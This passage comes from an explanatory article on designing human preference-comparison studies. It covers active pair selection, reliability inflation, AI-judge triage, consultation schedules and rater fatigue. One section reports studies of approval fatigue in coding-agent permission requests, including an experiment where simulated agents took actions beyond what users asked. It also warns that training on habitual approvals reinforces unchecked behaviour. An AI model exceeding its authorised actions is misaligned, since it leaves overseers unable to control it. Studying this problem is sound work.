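Information gain also doesn't measure effort directly. Choosing pairs by information gain avoids those a rater would probably get wrong, but two 3,000-word reports can differ greatly in quality and still take a long time to read. Bıyık and colleagues account for this by subtracting a penalty from each question's information. The penalty can reflect how long the question takes or how many similar questions the person has already seen. The software stops when no remaining question provides enough information to outweigh its penalty. The planner has to decide how many seconds of a rater's time one bit is worth,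 and timings from a pilot would be a sensible starting point.

### Does active selection beat random pairs?

An experiment with real raters found a clear benefit for a short questionnaire. In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to compare 25 policies for giving scarce critical-care beds to COVID-19 patients. The policies differed in features such as life-years saved and the survival rates of different age groups. After removing careless and repeat responses, the researchers had 193 participants.

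Each person answered ten actively chosen questions and ten random ones. Each active question was the one that would lead to the best guaranteed recommendation even if the person gave the least helpful answer. Half the people answered the active questions first, and everyone solved three short puzzles between the two sets to clear their minds. The software then recommended a policy from each set of answers, and each person chose between the two. Of the 155 people who had a preference, 94 chose the policy from the active questions and 61 chose the one from the random questions.

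Johnston and colleagues calculated the next question in advance for nearly 30,000 possible sequences of answers, so nobody had to wait for the software to choose one. The questionnaire took only six and a half minutes on average, so the result provides little evidence about tired raters. It also concerns finding one person's favourite from 25 options with ten questions, where a random selection from the 300 possible pairs can easily miss the important ones.

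Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) found much larger savings in comparisons with simulated raters. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, they tested ways of pairing 100 candidates with known scores. Their best method, a Swiss tournament that chose pairs with the highest $p(1-p)$, needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Random pairs analysed with the Bradley–Terry model needed more than 17,500 to do better.

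A planner shouldn't expect to save that much with people. The simulated raters answered close pairs more randomly, but those pairs took them no extra effort, and their answers never got worse as they went on. The random sample used for comparison was also unusually large, since 17,500 comparisons would cover every possible pair three and a half times. A Swiss tournament also needs all the answers from one round before it can choose the next pairs, which is awkward when raters work at different hours.

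The best pairs for training language models may be quite different from the best pairs for ranking. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 30 models to each prompt, selected one pair per prompt, and trained models on the results. An AI judge replaced human raters. The table shows how much each selection method improved a fine-tuned model's average benchmark score and a reward model's score, compared with the starting model.

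| How the software chose pairs | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty about the win probability (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two answers that might be the best (DTS) | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Large predicted gap in quality (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Selecting two likely winners gave worse results than random selection for both fine-tuned models and reward models. That method is good at finding strong answers, but a pair of strong answers provides little contrast to learn from. Fine-tuned models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs with large gaps between the answers beat those trained on 60,000 random pairs. The advantage was much smaller for reward models, and Melikidze and colleagues suggest that these benefit more from varied pairs than from large gaps.

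If the same holds with human raters, choosing informative pairs for fine-tuning may not make the raters' work much harder, because pairs with large gaps are usually easier to judge. The study can't confirm this because its AI judge scored each answer separately on four qualities, so it never had to make a difficult direct comparison. Pairs with large gaps are, however, a poor choice for ranking the best few candidates accurately.

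*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also used AI judges but found much less benefit from active selection. The researchers trained models with up to 7 billion parameters, choosing prompts on which the model's answers were least predictable and then pairs with a large predicted gap. This gave no consistent improvement in win rate over random pairs, and each cycle of selecting pairs and updating the model took about 20 times as long. Active selection did make training more stable for one small model, which lost almost no benchmark accuracy on average in two of the settings, compared with about 10 to 12 percentage points with random pairs.

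In Oh and colleagues' experiments, both answers in a pair came from the model being trained, whereas Melikidze and colleagues could choose from the answers of 30 models that differed widely in ability. Active selection may help more when the candidates vary more in quality. A planner can check how much they vary with little effort by comparing a random sample.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used simulated answers that always favoured the better option in its main experiments. In a test with crowd workers' judgments of simulated robot behaviour, none of the active methods, which choose which pairs to ask about, beat its random counterpart. The main method was designed for one rater, but the judgments came from many, who may have had different standards.

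Evidence from real raters best supports active selection when one person answers a few questions about options with known features. When many people contribute to a ranking or a training set, balanced random pairs are a reasonable default, and an active method should outperform them in a pilot before it is used instead.

### Why active selection can exaggerate reliability

Active selection, usually called adaptive pairing in assessment, can also make scores look more reliable than they are. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reported a reliability of 0.97 after 23 teachers and examiners compared 564 adaptively paired geography essays. But *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed in simulations that adaptive pairing can produce a scale separation reliability (SSR) above 0.8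 even when the answers are random.

If all the essays are equally good and raters choose by tossing a coin, some essays will still win their first few comparisons by luck. Adaptive pairing then matches them with other lucky winners, so those that keep winning appear to have beaten strong opponents, and the model raises their scores further. The unlucky essays sink in the same way. Few comparisons are between top and bottom essays, so there is little evidence that they are equal.

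Adaptive pairing stretches the scores apart. If the average squared standard error is 0.8, the scores of identical essays should have a variance of about 0.8, and the SSR should be about zero. If adaptive pairing increases the variance to 4 while the standard errors stay the same, the SSR rises to 0.8.

Vitello and Bramley (2017) looked for the same problem in real judgments in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* describes the study, in which two separate groups of examiners judged the same 150 GCSE English essays, one with adaptive pairs and the other with random pairs. The reported reliability with adaptive pairs was 0.97. The researchers then used comparisons of every possible pair within a subset of the essays to measure how far the scores had stretched, and the figure fell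 to 0.82. Reliability with random pairs was 0.70. The researchers later revised the 0.82 to 0.84 and the 0.70 to 0.72.

Even after the correction, the adaptive scores had higher reliability. But the scores from random pairs correlated slightly better with an outside measure of quality, the principal examiner's marks, both for the same essay and for a different one.

These findings changed how companies ran their assessments. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) reports that one company, Digital Assess, made its pairing less adaptive, and that No More Marking, which runs the largest platform, stopped investigating an adaptive system. The paper also warns that adaptive pairing and Swiss tournaments can bias the scores themselves, which may affect the order of candidates, and that existing statistical corrections don't fully solve the problem.

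A planner who uses active selection can check whether it has pushed the scores too far apart by reserving some comparisons for random pairs. In a project with 1,000 comparisons, the planner might draw 200 pairs at random before the work starts and mix them evenly into every rater's session. The analyst calculates the scores from the other 800 comparisons, then uses them to predict the 200 random ones. If the scores are too far apart, the model will overestimate how often the favourites win. It may predict 90% of the time, for example, when they actually win 75%. With 200 comparisons, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

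The analyst can also follow Vitello and Bramley and collect every pair within a small random subset. Fifteen essays require 105 comparisons.

The random pairs also provide a check for fatigue. Unlike actively chosen pairs, they have the same average difficulty at the start and end of a session, so a drop in accuracy on them is much better evidence that raters are tiring.

### Starting from an AI prediction

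At the start of an assessment, active selection has no comparisons to work with. De Vrindt and colleagues avoid this problem by having a language model predict each essay's score from its text. The analysis starts with these predictions and gradually corrects them using raters' comparisons. In the example with three chatbot answers, a prediction that gave C an 80% chance of being best would have been as informative as the first question.

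They tested the idea on 306 argumentative essays in Dutch, written by students aged about 16 for three assignments. For each assignment, they trained a Dutch language model on the scores from the other two, so the training data included no essays on the topic being scored. The best model's predictions accounted for 57% to 63% of the variance in the final scores. These predictions are a useful start, but they aren't accurate enough to replace the raters.

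De Vrindt and colleagues then replayed real assessors' past judgments in 20 random orders, with and without the predictions. With the predictions, reaching a reliability of 0.70 took 41%, 35% and 15% fewer judgments per essay in the three assignments, or 30% fewer on average. For two of the assignments, the number fell from more than nine to fewer than six. In a set of 135 essays, going from nine appearances per essay to six means about 200 fewer comparisons.

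The benefit largely disappeared after about ten judgments per essay. In two of the assignments, the scores that started from predictions then became slightly less reliable than those that didn't, perhaps because the researchers measured reliability against final scores calculated without predictions. An exam board aiming for 20 judgments per essay would therefore gain little from using predictions, but a teacher who needs a rough ranking after five or six could gain a lot.

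This method avoids the inflation problem because the predictions affect only the starting scores, not the choice of pairs. Errors in the predictions can still affect the results. If the language model overrates long essays, those essays will start with scores that are too high, and correcting them will take more human judgments.

### Deciding which pairs people should see

For some training data, the answer may be so predictable that nobody needs to judge the pair. Melikidze and colleagues tested a method that pairs the answer of a very small model with that of a much larger one from the same family, and assumes that the larger model's answer is better. In their main fine-tuning test, this method needed no judgments and gave the biggest improvement, +0.137. But it did badly with two other training methods, and its reward model improved by only 0.100, compared with 0.278 for random pairs.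 It also has no check for bad answers from the larger model.

A more flexible approach is to have an AI judge compare every pair first, accept its answers when it is confident, and send the remaining pairs to people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the broader problem of choosing the pair and the annotator together, since the value of a question depends on who answers it. An AI judge can be one of the annotators. It costs less than a person, but it may make the same mistake on every similar pair.

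Choosing who rates a pair can matter as much as choosing the pair. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses an earlier experiment in which people made simple visual comparisons, and finds that their sensitivity to the same difference varied by a factor of six. With a difference of one unit, the least sensitive participant would choose correctly about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94%. It therefore makes sense to send the hardest pairs to the most sensitive raters, provided that a constant run of hard pairs doesn't make their judgments worse. The paper also shows that response times help distinguish a close pair from one where the rater missed a large difference.

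The same danger arises when an AI judge handles all the easy pairs. Suppose a project has 700 easy pairs that take a person 20 seconds each and 300 hard pairs that take 40 seconds each. Judging all 1,000 takes 7.2 hours. If the AI handles the easy ones, people judge 70% fewer pairs, but the work still takes 3.3 hours, only 54% less. Every remaining question is hard, and Bıyık and colleagues cite earlier research showing that robots can frustrate people by asking difficult questions.

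Using only hard pairs also makes it harder to tell whether raters are paying attention. If careful raters are right on 90% of easy pairs and 65% of hard ones, then by Lee's rule of thumb it takes about 16 easy pairs, or about 117 hard ones, to distinguish a careful rater from someone clicking at random.

If the planner sends people only the pairs the AI judge is uncertain about, they will also have no chance to correct its confident mistakes. In the example about cooked rice, a judge that strongly favours long, well-organised answers might confidently choose the one with the dangerous advice.

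A planner can reduce all of these risks by also giving people a random fifth of the pairs on which the AI judge is confident. In the example, this adds 140 easy pairs and 47 minutes, bringing the total to 4.1 hours. If the AI judge is wrong on 5% of easy pairs and people are wrong on 10%, they will disagree on about 20 of the 140. Around six will be the AI judge's mistakes and the rest the raters'. A few extra judgments on the 20 pairs should show who was wrong in each case, and whether the AI judge's mistakes have something in common.

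## Deciding how often to consult the rater

The essays and paintings in the earlier examples existed before anyone judged them. In reward-model training and interactive search, a program keeps producing new candidates while the rater works, so the planner has to decide when to ask as well as which pairs to show.

Suppose a designer is guiding a program's search for a new chair. The program starts with a hundred random designs, and in each generation it discards the worst and varies the rest. In the first generation, most of the chairs would fall over, so choosing between two of them reveals little about which good chair the designer would like. By the last generation, every remaining chair may have straight legs, and it is too late to find out that the designer prefers curved ones. Questions in the generations between are more useful, but each consultation interrupts the designer's other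 work.

### What each interruption costs

Say the designer will make 60 comparisons at one minute each. At the start of every consultation, they need three minutes to put other work aside and remember what the search has produced so far.

| Consultations | Comparisons in each | Time judging | Time resuming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 min | 3 min | 63 min |
| 6 | 10 | 60 min | 18 min | 78 min |
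| 60 | 1 | 60 min | 180 min | 240 min |

Asking one question at a time takes almost four times as long as asking them all at once. But a single block requires an hour of continuous judging, and the program can't ask about anything it produces afterwards. Six consultations take only 15 minutes longer than a single block and give the designer five more chances to change the direction of the search.

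These totals depend heavily on the three-minute resuming time. If the program sends single pairs to the designer's phone and the designer needs 15 seconds to get back into the task each time, resuming takes 15 minutes in total for 60 separate questions, compared with 18 minutes for six blocks at three minutes each. A planner can estimate the resuming time in a pilot by comparing how long people take on the first pair of each consultation with how long they take on later pairs.

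Raters may also have to wait for the program. In an experiment in *RIME* (2024), five people trained simulated robots by comparing short clips, and training paused whenever the program needed answers. For a hopping robot, the judging took only about five minutes, but people also had to wait while the program trained the robot and prepared new clips. Each person judged shuffled pairs from two training runs at once. The researchers did this to compare two training methods fairly, but it also means fewer sittings when one person has to guide several runs.

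Christiano and colleagues avoided the pauses by letting training continue while contractors answered, which only works well if answers arrive steadily. Their contractors worked at uneven rates, so many answers could come from a short stretch of training and cover a narrow range of behaviour. This may be one reason why, on Atari games, a set of human answers was often only about as useful as a simulated set 40% smaller. Contractors' mistakes and their disagreements with each other may be others.

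### Asking early, late or throughout

Christiano and colleagues also tested asking all the questions at the beginning, using simulated answers and the same total number of questions. The results were poor. In the table-tennis game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same shots.

The clips from the start of training showed only clumsy play, so the reward model learned only part of what makes play good. As training continued, the program reached situations that nobody had judged, and there were no new answers to correct the reward model's mistakes about them. A chair search that consults the designer only about the first generation has the same problem.

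In their main experiments, Christiano and colleagues spread the questions over the whole run at a falling rate, collecting as many answers between steps one million and two million as between two and four million. The early answers provide a usable reward model from the start, and the later ones keep it up to date as the program's behaviour changes.

The shape of the schedule seems to matter much less than continuing to ask. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of tests for this kind of training, compared three schedules with the same total number of questions. One had the same number of questions in every session, one started with twice as many and tapered off, and one started with half as many and built up. In most of the tasks, neither uneven schedule did much better than the even one. But the simulated teacher in these tests always chose the better clip, so the results don't show which schedule is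 best for people who need practice at the start or grow tired towards the end.

Simulations of interactive search support the same conclusion. Tests on packing, scheduling and facility-location problems used a formula in place of a person to pick the best and worst of six candidates at each consultation. The timing made surprisingly little difference, whether the consultations came mostly early, mostly in the middle, mostly late or at both ends of the search. A moderate number of consultations was enough to find very good solutions, even when some of the answers were slightly inconsistent.

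Some search programs run for a long time before asking the rater for any comparisons. Waiting is reasonable if the program deliberately keeps a wide variety of candidates, such as chairs ranging from cheap and flimsy to expensive and sturdy. When the rater first sees them, the candidates are worth comparing and the search can still go in most directions. Waiting is riskier if the program improves a single design or behaviour, because it may spend the whole wait going in the wrong direction.

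### Stopping when answers no longer change the result

Searches often fix the number of consultations in advance. In *Direct Preference-Based Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization with Dueling Bandits*, Huang, Wang and Li (2025) argue that this can create unnecessary work, because the search may already have found what the person wants or may be stuck. Their method stops asking when new answers barely change what the program has inferred.

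The method is for searches with several conflicting aims, such as making a chair both cheap and sturdy. These searches often hold more than 100 candidates, and Huang and colleagues say that a standard method that treats each one separately would need thousands of comparisons. Their program sorts the candidates into a few groups with similar cost and sturdiness. Each question shows the rater a random candidate from each of two groups. With five groups there are only 10 pairs to learn about, compared with 4,950 pairs among 100 individual candidates.

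The program chooses which groups to compare by counting how often each group has beaten each of the others. It first picks a group that could plausibly beat the most rivals, given the results so far, and then an opponent that could plausibly beat that group. Both choices are partly random, because the program draws a win rate for each pair of groups from the range that fits the results. That range is wide for groups with few comparisons, so they still get picked sometimes. Each answer counts as a win for the preferred candidate and its group, and as a loss for the other candidate and its group.

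A consultation ends after a set number of comparisons. The program uses the wins and losses to estimate a bell-shaped curve over the possible designs, centred on the person's likely favourite and wider when the evidence is less clear. It combines this curve with those from earlier consultations, giving more weight to the narrower ones. The combined curve guides which candidates survive into the following generations. In the example schedule, the search runs for half its generations before the first consultation.

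The program stops consulting the person when the combined curve hardly changes from one consultation to the next. It measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, whose standard form is:

$$D = \sum_i p(x_i)\log\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here $p(x_i)$ is the probability of design $x_i$ under the old curve and $q(x_i)$ is its probability under the new one. If the curves are identical, $D$ is zero. Huang and colleagues stop when $D$ falls below 0.001. For a single bell curve that moves without changing its width, $D$ is $d^2/2$, where $d$ is the distance moved in standard deviations. In that case, they stop when the centre moves by less than about 4.5% of a standard deviation.

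Huang and colleagues tested the method on 48 problems, including designing RNA molecules and predicting protein structures. With the threshold of 0.001, it stopped after fewer than ten consultations. Thresholds of 0.1 and 0.000001 gave comparable results, but 0.1 risks stopping too early and 0.000001 leads to more consultations. Using more groups tended to help on problems with more than two aims, but the number of groups made little difference on problems with two.

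All the answers were simulated, so the experiments measure how quickly the program's estimate settles, not whether a person would still answer carefully at the ninth consultation. The figure also counts consultations, not comparisons. In one variant the researchers tested, each consultation could include up to 100 comparisons, so ten consultations could mean 1,000 questions.

The stopping rule is also less reliable when people change their minds. Because the combined curve includes all the earlier consultations, each new one tends to move it less. With equal weights, the second consultation would supply half of the curve and the tenth only a tenth. The curve can therefore settle because the program has found what the person wants, or because the latest answers no longer count for much. Before stopping, a planner can ask the person to compare the current favourite with a few candidates from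 other groups, and continue the search if the favourite keeps losing.

### Human answers over successive rounds

Human answers may be more accurate at some stages of training than at others, whereas simulated answers can be equally accurate throughout. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, compared the two while training a simulated figure to stand, walk and run. Ten rounds of questions, 20,000 training steps apart, each supplied 100 usable comparisons. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the majority's choice counted as the human answer. The simulated answer was always the clip that scored higher under the task's official formula.

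In the table, a value of 1 means the figure performed as well as one trained directly on the official score. The first two rows come from a separate test that used only the first round of answers.

| Stage and source of answers | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one round, human | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| After one round, simulated | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| During the ten rounds, human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
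| During the ten rounds, simulated | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last round, human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| After the last round, simulated | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Human answers were more useful than answers from the official formula at the very beginning, when the figure was mostly flailing. People can often see that one clumsy attempt is closer to standing up than another, even if the formula scores them almost the same. Over all ten rounds, the two kinds of answers worked about equally well. A gap appeared only after the questions stopped, and it was largest for standing.

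Metcalf and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of the late pairs. As the figure gets closer to the target behaviour, the clips look more alike and people find it harder to say which is better. Tired raters are a less likely explanation, since a few careless answers would rarely change a majority of 50.

Part of the gap may also come from people wanting something slightly different from what the formula rewards. The figure that people trained to walk was running, with both feet off the ground at times, though they were presumably happy with what they saw. The researchers measured success with the same formula that produced the simulated answers, so any such difference counts against the human answers.

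The last answers came at step 190,000 of 500,000, so the figure trained for more than 60% of the run on a reward model that nobody was correcting. This did little harm when the answers were perfect. If humans are answering, it may be worth saving some comparisons for later in the run and choosing pairs that still differ visibly, but the study did not test this.

### When the rater's preferences change

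People steering a search often explore what is possible before they settle on what they want. The designer might ask for the cheapest chair, see how flimsy the cheap ones are, and decide that sturdiness matters more. The designer gave the early answers honestly and carefully, but they are now misleading because they no longer match what the designer wants.

Shavarani, Golabi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Detection of Relevant Objectives and Adaptation to Preference Drifts*, simulated such changes during a search in which the program also had to work out which aims mattered to the person. They found that detecting a change and discarding outdated or contradictory answers improved the final solutions. They also describe two remedies from earlier work, giving older answers less weight and keeping an archive of discarded candidates so that the search can quickly return to a region it had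 abandoned.

Giving older answers less weight helps the estimate follow changes in taste but makes it less precise. Suppose the designer favoured cheap chairs in the first three of five consultations and sturdy ones in the last two. With equal weights, cheapness gets 60% of the weight and sturdiness 40%. If each consultation counts half as much as the one after it, sturdiness gets 77%, but the estimate is only about as precise as one from 2.8 equally weighted consultations. If the designer's taste never changed, the program has discarded nearly half of the information.

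A contradictory answer may also come from a tired rater who clicked on the wrong chair. A program that treats every contradiction as a change of mind will discard good early answers because of bad late ones. Asking about the same pair again at the start of the next consultation, when the rater is fresher, helps distinguish a mistake from a change of mind. Someone who has changed their mind will probably give the new answer again.

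Raters can change their minds, which is also a reason not to leave the last consultation until the end. Shavarani and colleagues cite a study in which the frequency of these changes affected how well the final candidates matched the rater's wishes, particularly when the search had too few generations to adapt.

### Calculating when to interrupt

Work on AI agents offers a way to calculate when an interruption is worthwhile. Agents are programs that carry out tasks with many steps, such as filling an online shopping basket, and most show the user only the finished result. In interviews for *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), seven of eight people disliked this, but checking every step was unattractive too. One said that in that case, "I'd rather do it myself".

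Zhou and colleagues noticed that people usually handled errors in the same way. They looked at the result and, if it was wrong, went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid the work from there. The researchers turned this sequence into a formula for the expected time if the user last checked after step $i$ and will next check after step $j$. With the same times for every step, and leaving out the time to explain the correction, it becomes:

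$$T(i,j)=c+P\,V(j)+\sum_{m=i+1}^{j} q_m\big[(m-i)\,d+(j-m+1)\,r+V(m-1)\big]$$

The check takes $c$ seconds. With probability $P$ all the steps since the last check are correct, and the remaining work takes an expected $V(j)$ seconds. With probability $q_m$ the first mistake is at step $m$. The user then spends $d$ seconds inspecting each step up to the mistake, the agent spends $r$ seconds redoing each step from the mistake onwards, and the process continues from the last correct step. A computer finds the set of checks that minimizes the expected time by working backwards from the end of the task, where there is always a check.

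Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step 2 of an eight-step shopping task, where each step takes 20 seconds to redo. If the user finds the mistake at the end, the agent has to redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. If the user finds it at a check after step 4, the agent has to redo only three steps, which takes 60 seconds. A mistake at step 7 takes 40 seconds to fix with or without that check, so the check only adds time.

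Zhou and colleagues tested the calculated checks with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent in shopping, image-editing and cooking-game tasks. The agent's assumed accuracy was 87.5% to 93% per step, which gives it about a one in three chance of finishing a task correctly. With checks along the way, people took an average of 229 seconds per task, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. The intermediate checks reduced the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks.

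Checks also became 38% quicker on average, because people had to think about only the most recent steps. Similarly, a designer in a chair search might remember the last batch of candidates more easily if the previous consultation was recent. A planner who assumes that resuming always takes the same amount of time may therefore overestimate the time needed for frequent consultations.

The formula assumes that a result is clearly right or wrong and that the user always notices which. A comparison is weaker evidence, since a rater who is right 80% of the time will send the search the wrong way on one answer in five. Several comparisons per consultation are therefore safer than one. The experiment shows that well-timed interruptions can save time, but its sessions lasted only about 15 minutes, so it doesn't show how people respond to interruptions after several hours.

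### Constant questions and automatic approval

Some evidence about longer periods comes from diary studies, in which people answer short questionnaires several times a day. In *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden*, Stone and colleagues randomly assigned people with chronic pain or similar conditions to answer 3, 6 or 12 questionnaires a day for two weeks. Later, those who had answered more often rated the study as more of a burden. But they had also answered more questionnaires in total, 168 at the highest frequency and 42 at the lowest, so the experiment can't show whether the interruptions or the amount of work bothered them.

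Burden can affect the answers too. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* describes interviews with people who had answered such questionnaires for many months. They had coped by answering quickly, and their answers had become more neutral. A tie is the equivalent of a neutral answer in pairwise comparison, so a rising share of ties may be a warning sign if the pairs haven't become more evenly matched.

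AI agents have made constant requests an everyday problem. A coding agent may ask for permission each time it needs to change a file or run a command. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about these requests and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds", which defeated the purpose of using a fast tool.

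These are self-reports, and becoming less careful isn't always a mistake. Someone who has seen an agent make a hundred harmless changes has good reason to look less closely at the next one. In the survey, 77% said they still checked more carefully when an agent asked to write or delete files or to gain greater privileges. Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that users of one coding agent approve 93% of its requests. A high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue, because most of the requests may have deserved approval.

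In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether fewer requests would lead to better decisions. In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve or reject every action. A second group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. A third group left the decisions to an AI reviewer.

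The standing rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but about 60% of the unwanted actions went through for people who used them, 20 percentage points more than in the group that judged every action. The rules didn't reliably save time either, once Yan included the time people spent setting them up. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When asked, they explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through.

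The groups differed in more than the number of requests, so the experiment doesn't prove that asking less often made people less careful. For example, people who had just set rules might have felt already protected. But the experiment is evidence against assuming that people's answers will improve if they are asked for fewer of them.

Approving a request also differs from comparing two candidates. An approval lets the work continue, while a refusal usually delays it, so someone in a hurry has a reason to approve. In a comparison, the program continues whichever candidate the rater picks, so a hurried rater has no such reason to favour one. Random placement turns a habit of clicking on the left into noise. Most permission requests are probably harmless, so automatic approval is right most of the time, whereas automatic clicking in a comparison is right only half the time.

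The findings about attention are more likely to carry over. People who are busy with their own work want to get rid of an interruption quickly, whatever it is about, so it is better to let a designer choose when to answer a batch of pairs than to block the screen until they click. Repeated answers are also weak evidence of a stable preference if people give them out of habit. If a developer trains a model on approvals given out of habit, the model learns to do more of what people have stopped checking. Mitchell and colleagues warn that training could reinforce poor oversight in this way.

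### Setting the frequency

Consultation frequency is hard to study in people because asking more often usually means asking more questions in total. This was true of the diary experiment and of the checks on agents. The tests by Christiano and colleagues and in *B-Pref* kept the total fixed but used simulated answers. None of these studies shows how spreading the same number of questions over more or fewer consultations affects how carefully people answer.

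A planner can test whether consulting the rater more often is worth the added interruptions. Each designer could steer two searches with 60 comparisons each, one in 4 consultations of 15 and the other in 12 consultations of 5, with half of the designers starting with each schedule. At three minutes per interruption, a designer spends 12 minutes resuming work under the first schedule and 36 under the second. Each designer then compares the final chairs from the two searches without knowing which schedule produced them. If the designers show no preference for the chairs from the more frequent schedule, the extra 24 minutes are wasted.

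Until there is such a test, 4 consultations of 15 comparisons each are a reasonable starting point for the chair search. The survey evidence supports asking for up to about 15 short, simple choices without a general decline in quality. The first consultation can wait until most of the chairs stand up, and the last should leave enough generations for the search to respond if the designer has a change of mind. If the designer's favourite hardly changes between the second and third consultations, the fourth can be just a few comparisons between that favourite and very different chairs.

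## Scheduling the work and checking for tired answers

When all the candidates exist before judging starts, as essays do, the planner can schedule all the judging in advance. Suppose a team ranks 100 short essays, with each one in ten comparisons, the fewest that Verhavert and colleagues found sufficient for a reliability of .70. That makes 500 pairs, or 50 for each of ten raters. If a pair takes 90 seconds, each rater needs 75 minutes, which can be split into three 25-minute sessions on different days.

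The 90-second estimate should come from a pilot, because the rest of the schedule depends on it. If a pair takes three minutes instead, each rater has two and a half hours of work, and the team needs either twice as many raters or six sessions from each.

The timetable also needs room for questions that don't count towards the ranking. Raters may still be learning on the first few pairs, so each session can start with a warm-up pair whose answer the team discards. Repeated pairs and pairs with a known answer help show whether raters are still paying attention.

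| Questions for one rater | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| New pairs | 18 | 16 | 16 | 50 |
| Repeated pairs | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pairs with a known answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| All questions | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Minutes | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 |

The extra questions lengthen the project from 12.5 hours of judging to 15. One warm-up per session is fewer than some standards recommend. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, publishes a standard for tests in which people score television pictures. *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023) recommends discarding about five items at the start of the first session and about three at the start of each later one. This adds little time when an item takes a few seconds, but with essays the eight extra pairs would take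 each rater another 12 minutes.

### Order and sides

If every rater judged the essays in the same order, the same essays would always come last, when raters are most tired. Suppose an essay beats an average opponent 80% of the time with fresh raters, and 67% of the time once fatigue has halved their scale. An analyst who assumes a constant scale will put the essay 1.39 units above average if all its comparisons come early, and 0.69 if they all come late. An essay judged late may therefore rank below weaker essays that raters saw first.

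If half of the essay's comparisons come early and half late, it wins about 73% of them and its score is about 1.0. The other essays' scores shrink by about the same proportion, so the ranking hardly changes. Every candidate should therefore appear both early and late.

Shuffling the pairs separately for each rater prevents the worst imbalances, but about 11 of the 100 essays would still, by chance, have at least eight of their ten appearances in the same half of the sessions. The ITU recommends a random order arranged so that the effects of tiredness balance out between sessions.

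One way to do this is to show every rater all 100 essays once, as 50 pairs. For every two raters, software randomly splits the essays into two new groups of 50, X and Y. One rater judges pairs from X in the first half of every session and pairs from Y in the second half, and the other rater does the reverse. The software draws new pairs from these groups for each rater. Every essay then appears five times early in a session and five times late. If a rater drops out before starting, every essay loses one comparison.

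The software should also choose at random which essay goes on the left, so that a habit of clicking on one side adds noise without favouring any essay. Running the software a few hundred times before the work starts would reveal a fault in the randomisation. Johnston and colleagues, who asked Mechanical Turk workers about policies for allocating hospital beds, randomised the sides and found no detectable effect of position on their main result. But in the final question, the policy from the active method appeared on the left for 117 people and on the right for 76. A fair coin gives a split that uneven only about four times in a thousand, so something may have gone wrong with the randomisation.

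### How long a session should last

The ITU says that a session "should not last more than half an hour", but cites no experiment to support this. Researchers often follow the limit anyway. In *A Subjective and Objective Study of Space-Time Subsampled Video Quality* (2021), people needed about 90 minutes to watch and score 437 short videos. To avoid fatigue, the researchers split the work into three half-hour sessions at least 24 hours apart, much like the essay timetable. But each session contained about 160 videos, while the essay raters judge 20 pairs in the same time.

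Other limits are no better supported. *Cumulative Quality Modeling for HTTP Adaptive Streaming* (2019) cites a different ITU standard for its claim that rating for more than an hour and a half may cause fatigue and boredom. Its participants attended sessions on four days, each lasting about an hour and a half with an hour of rating. In *A time-scale modification dataset with subjective quality labels* (2020), participants rated sped-up and slowed-down recordings. The researchers cut some sessions from 100 recordings to 60 because participants commented on the length. Anyone who wanted to do another session first had to take a break as long as the session they had just finished. Complaints are a good reason to shorten a session, since unhappy raters may leave, but they don't show that accuracy had fallen.

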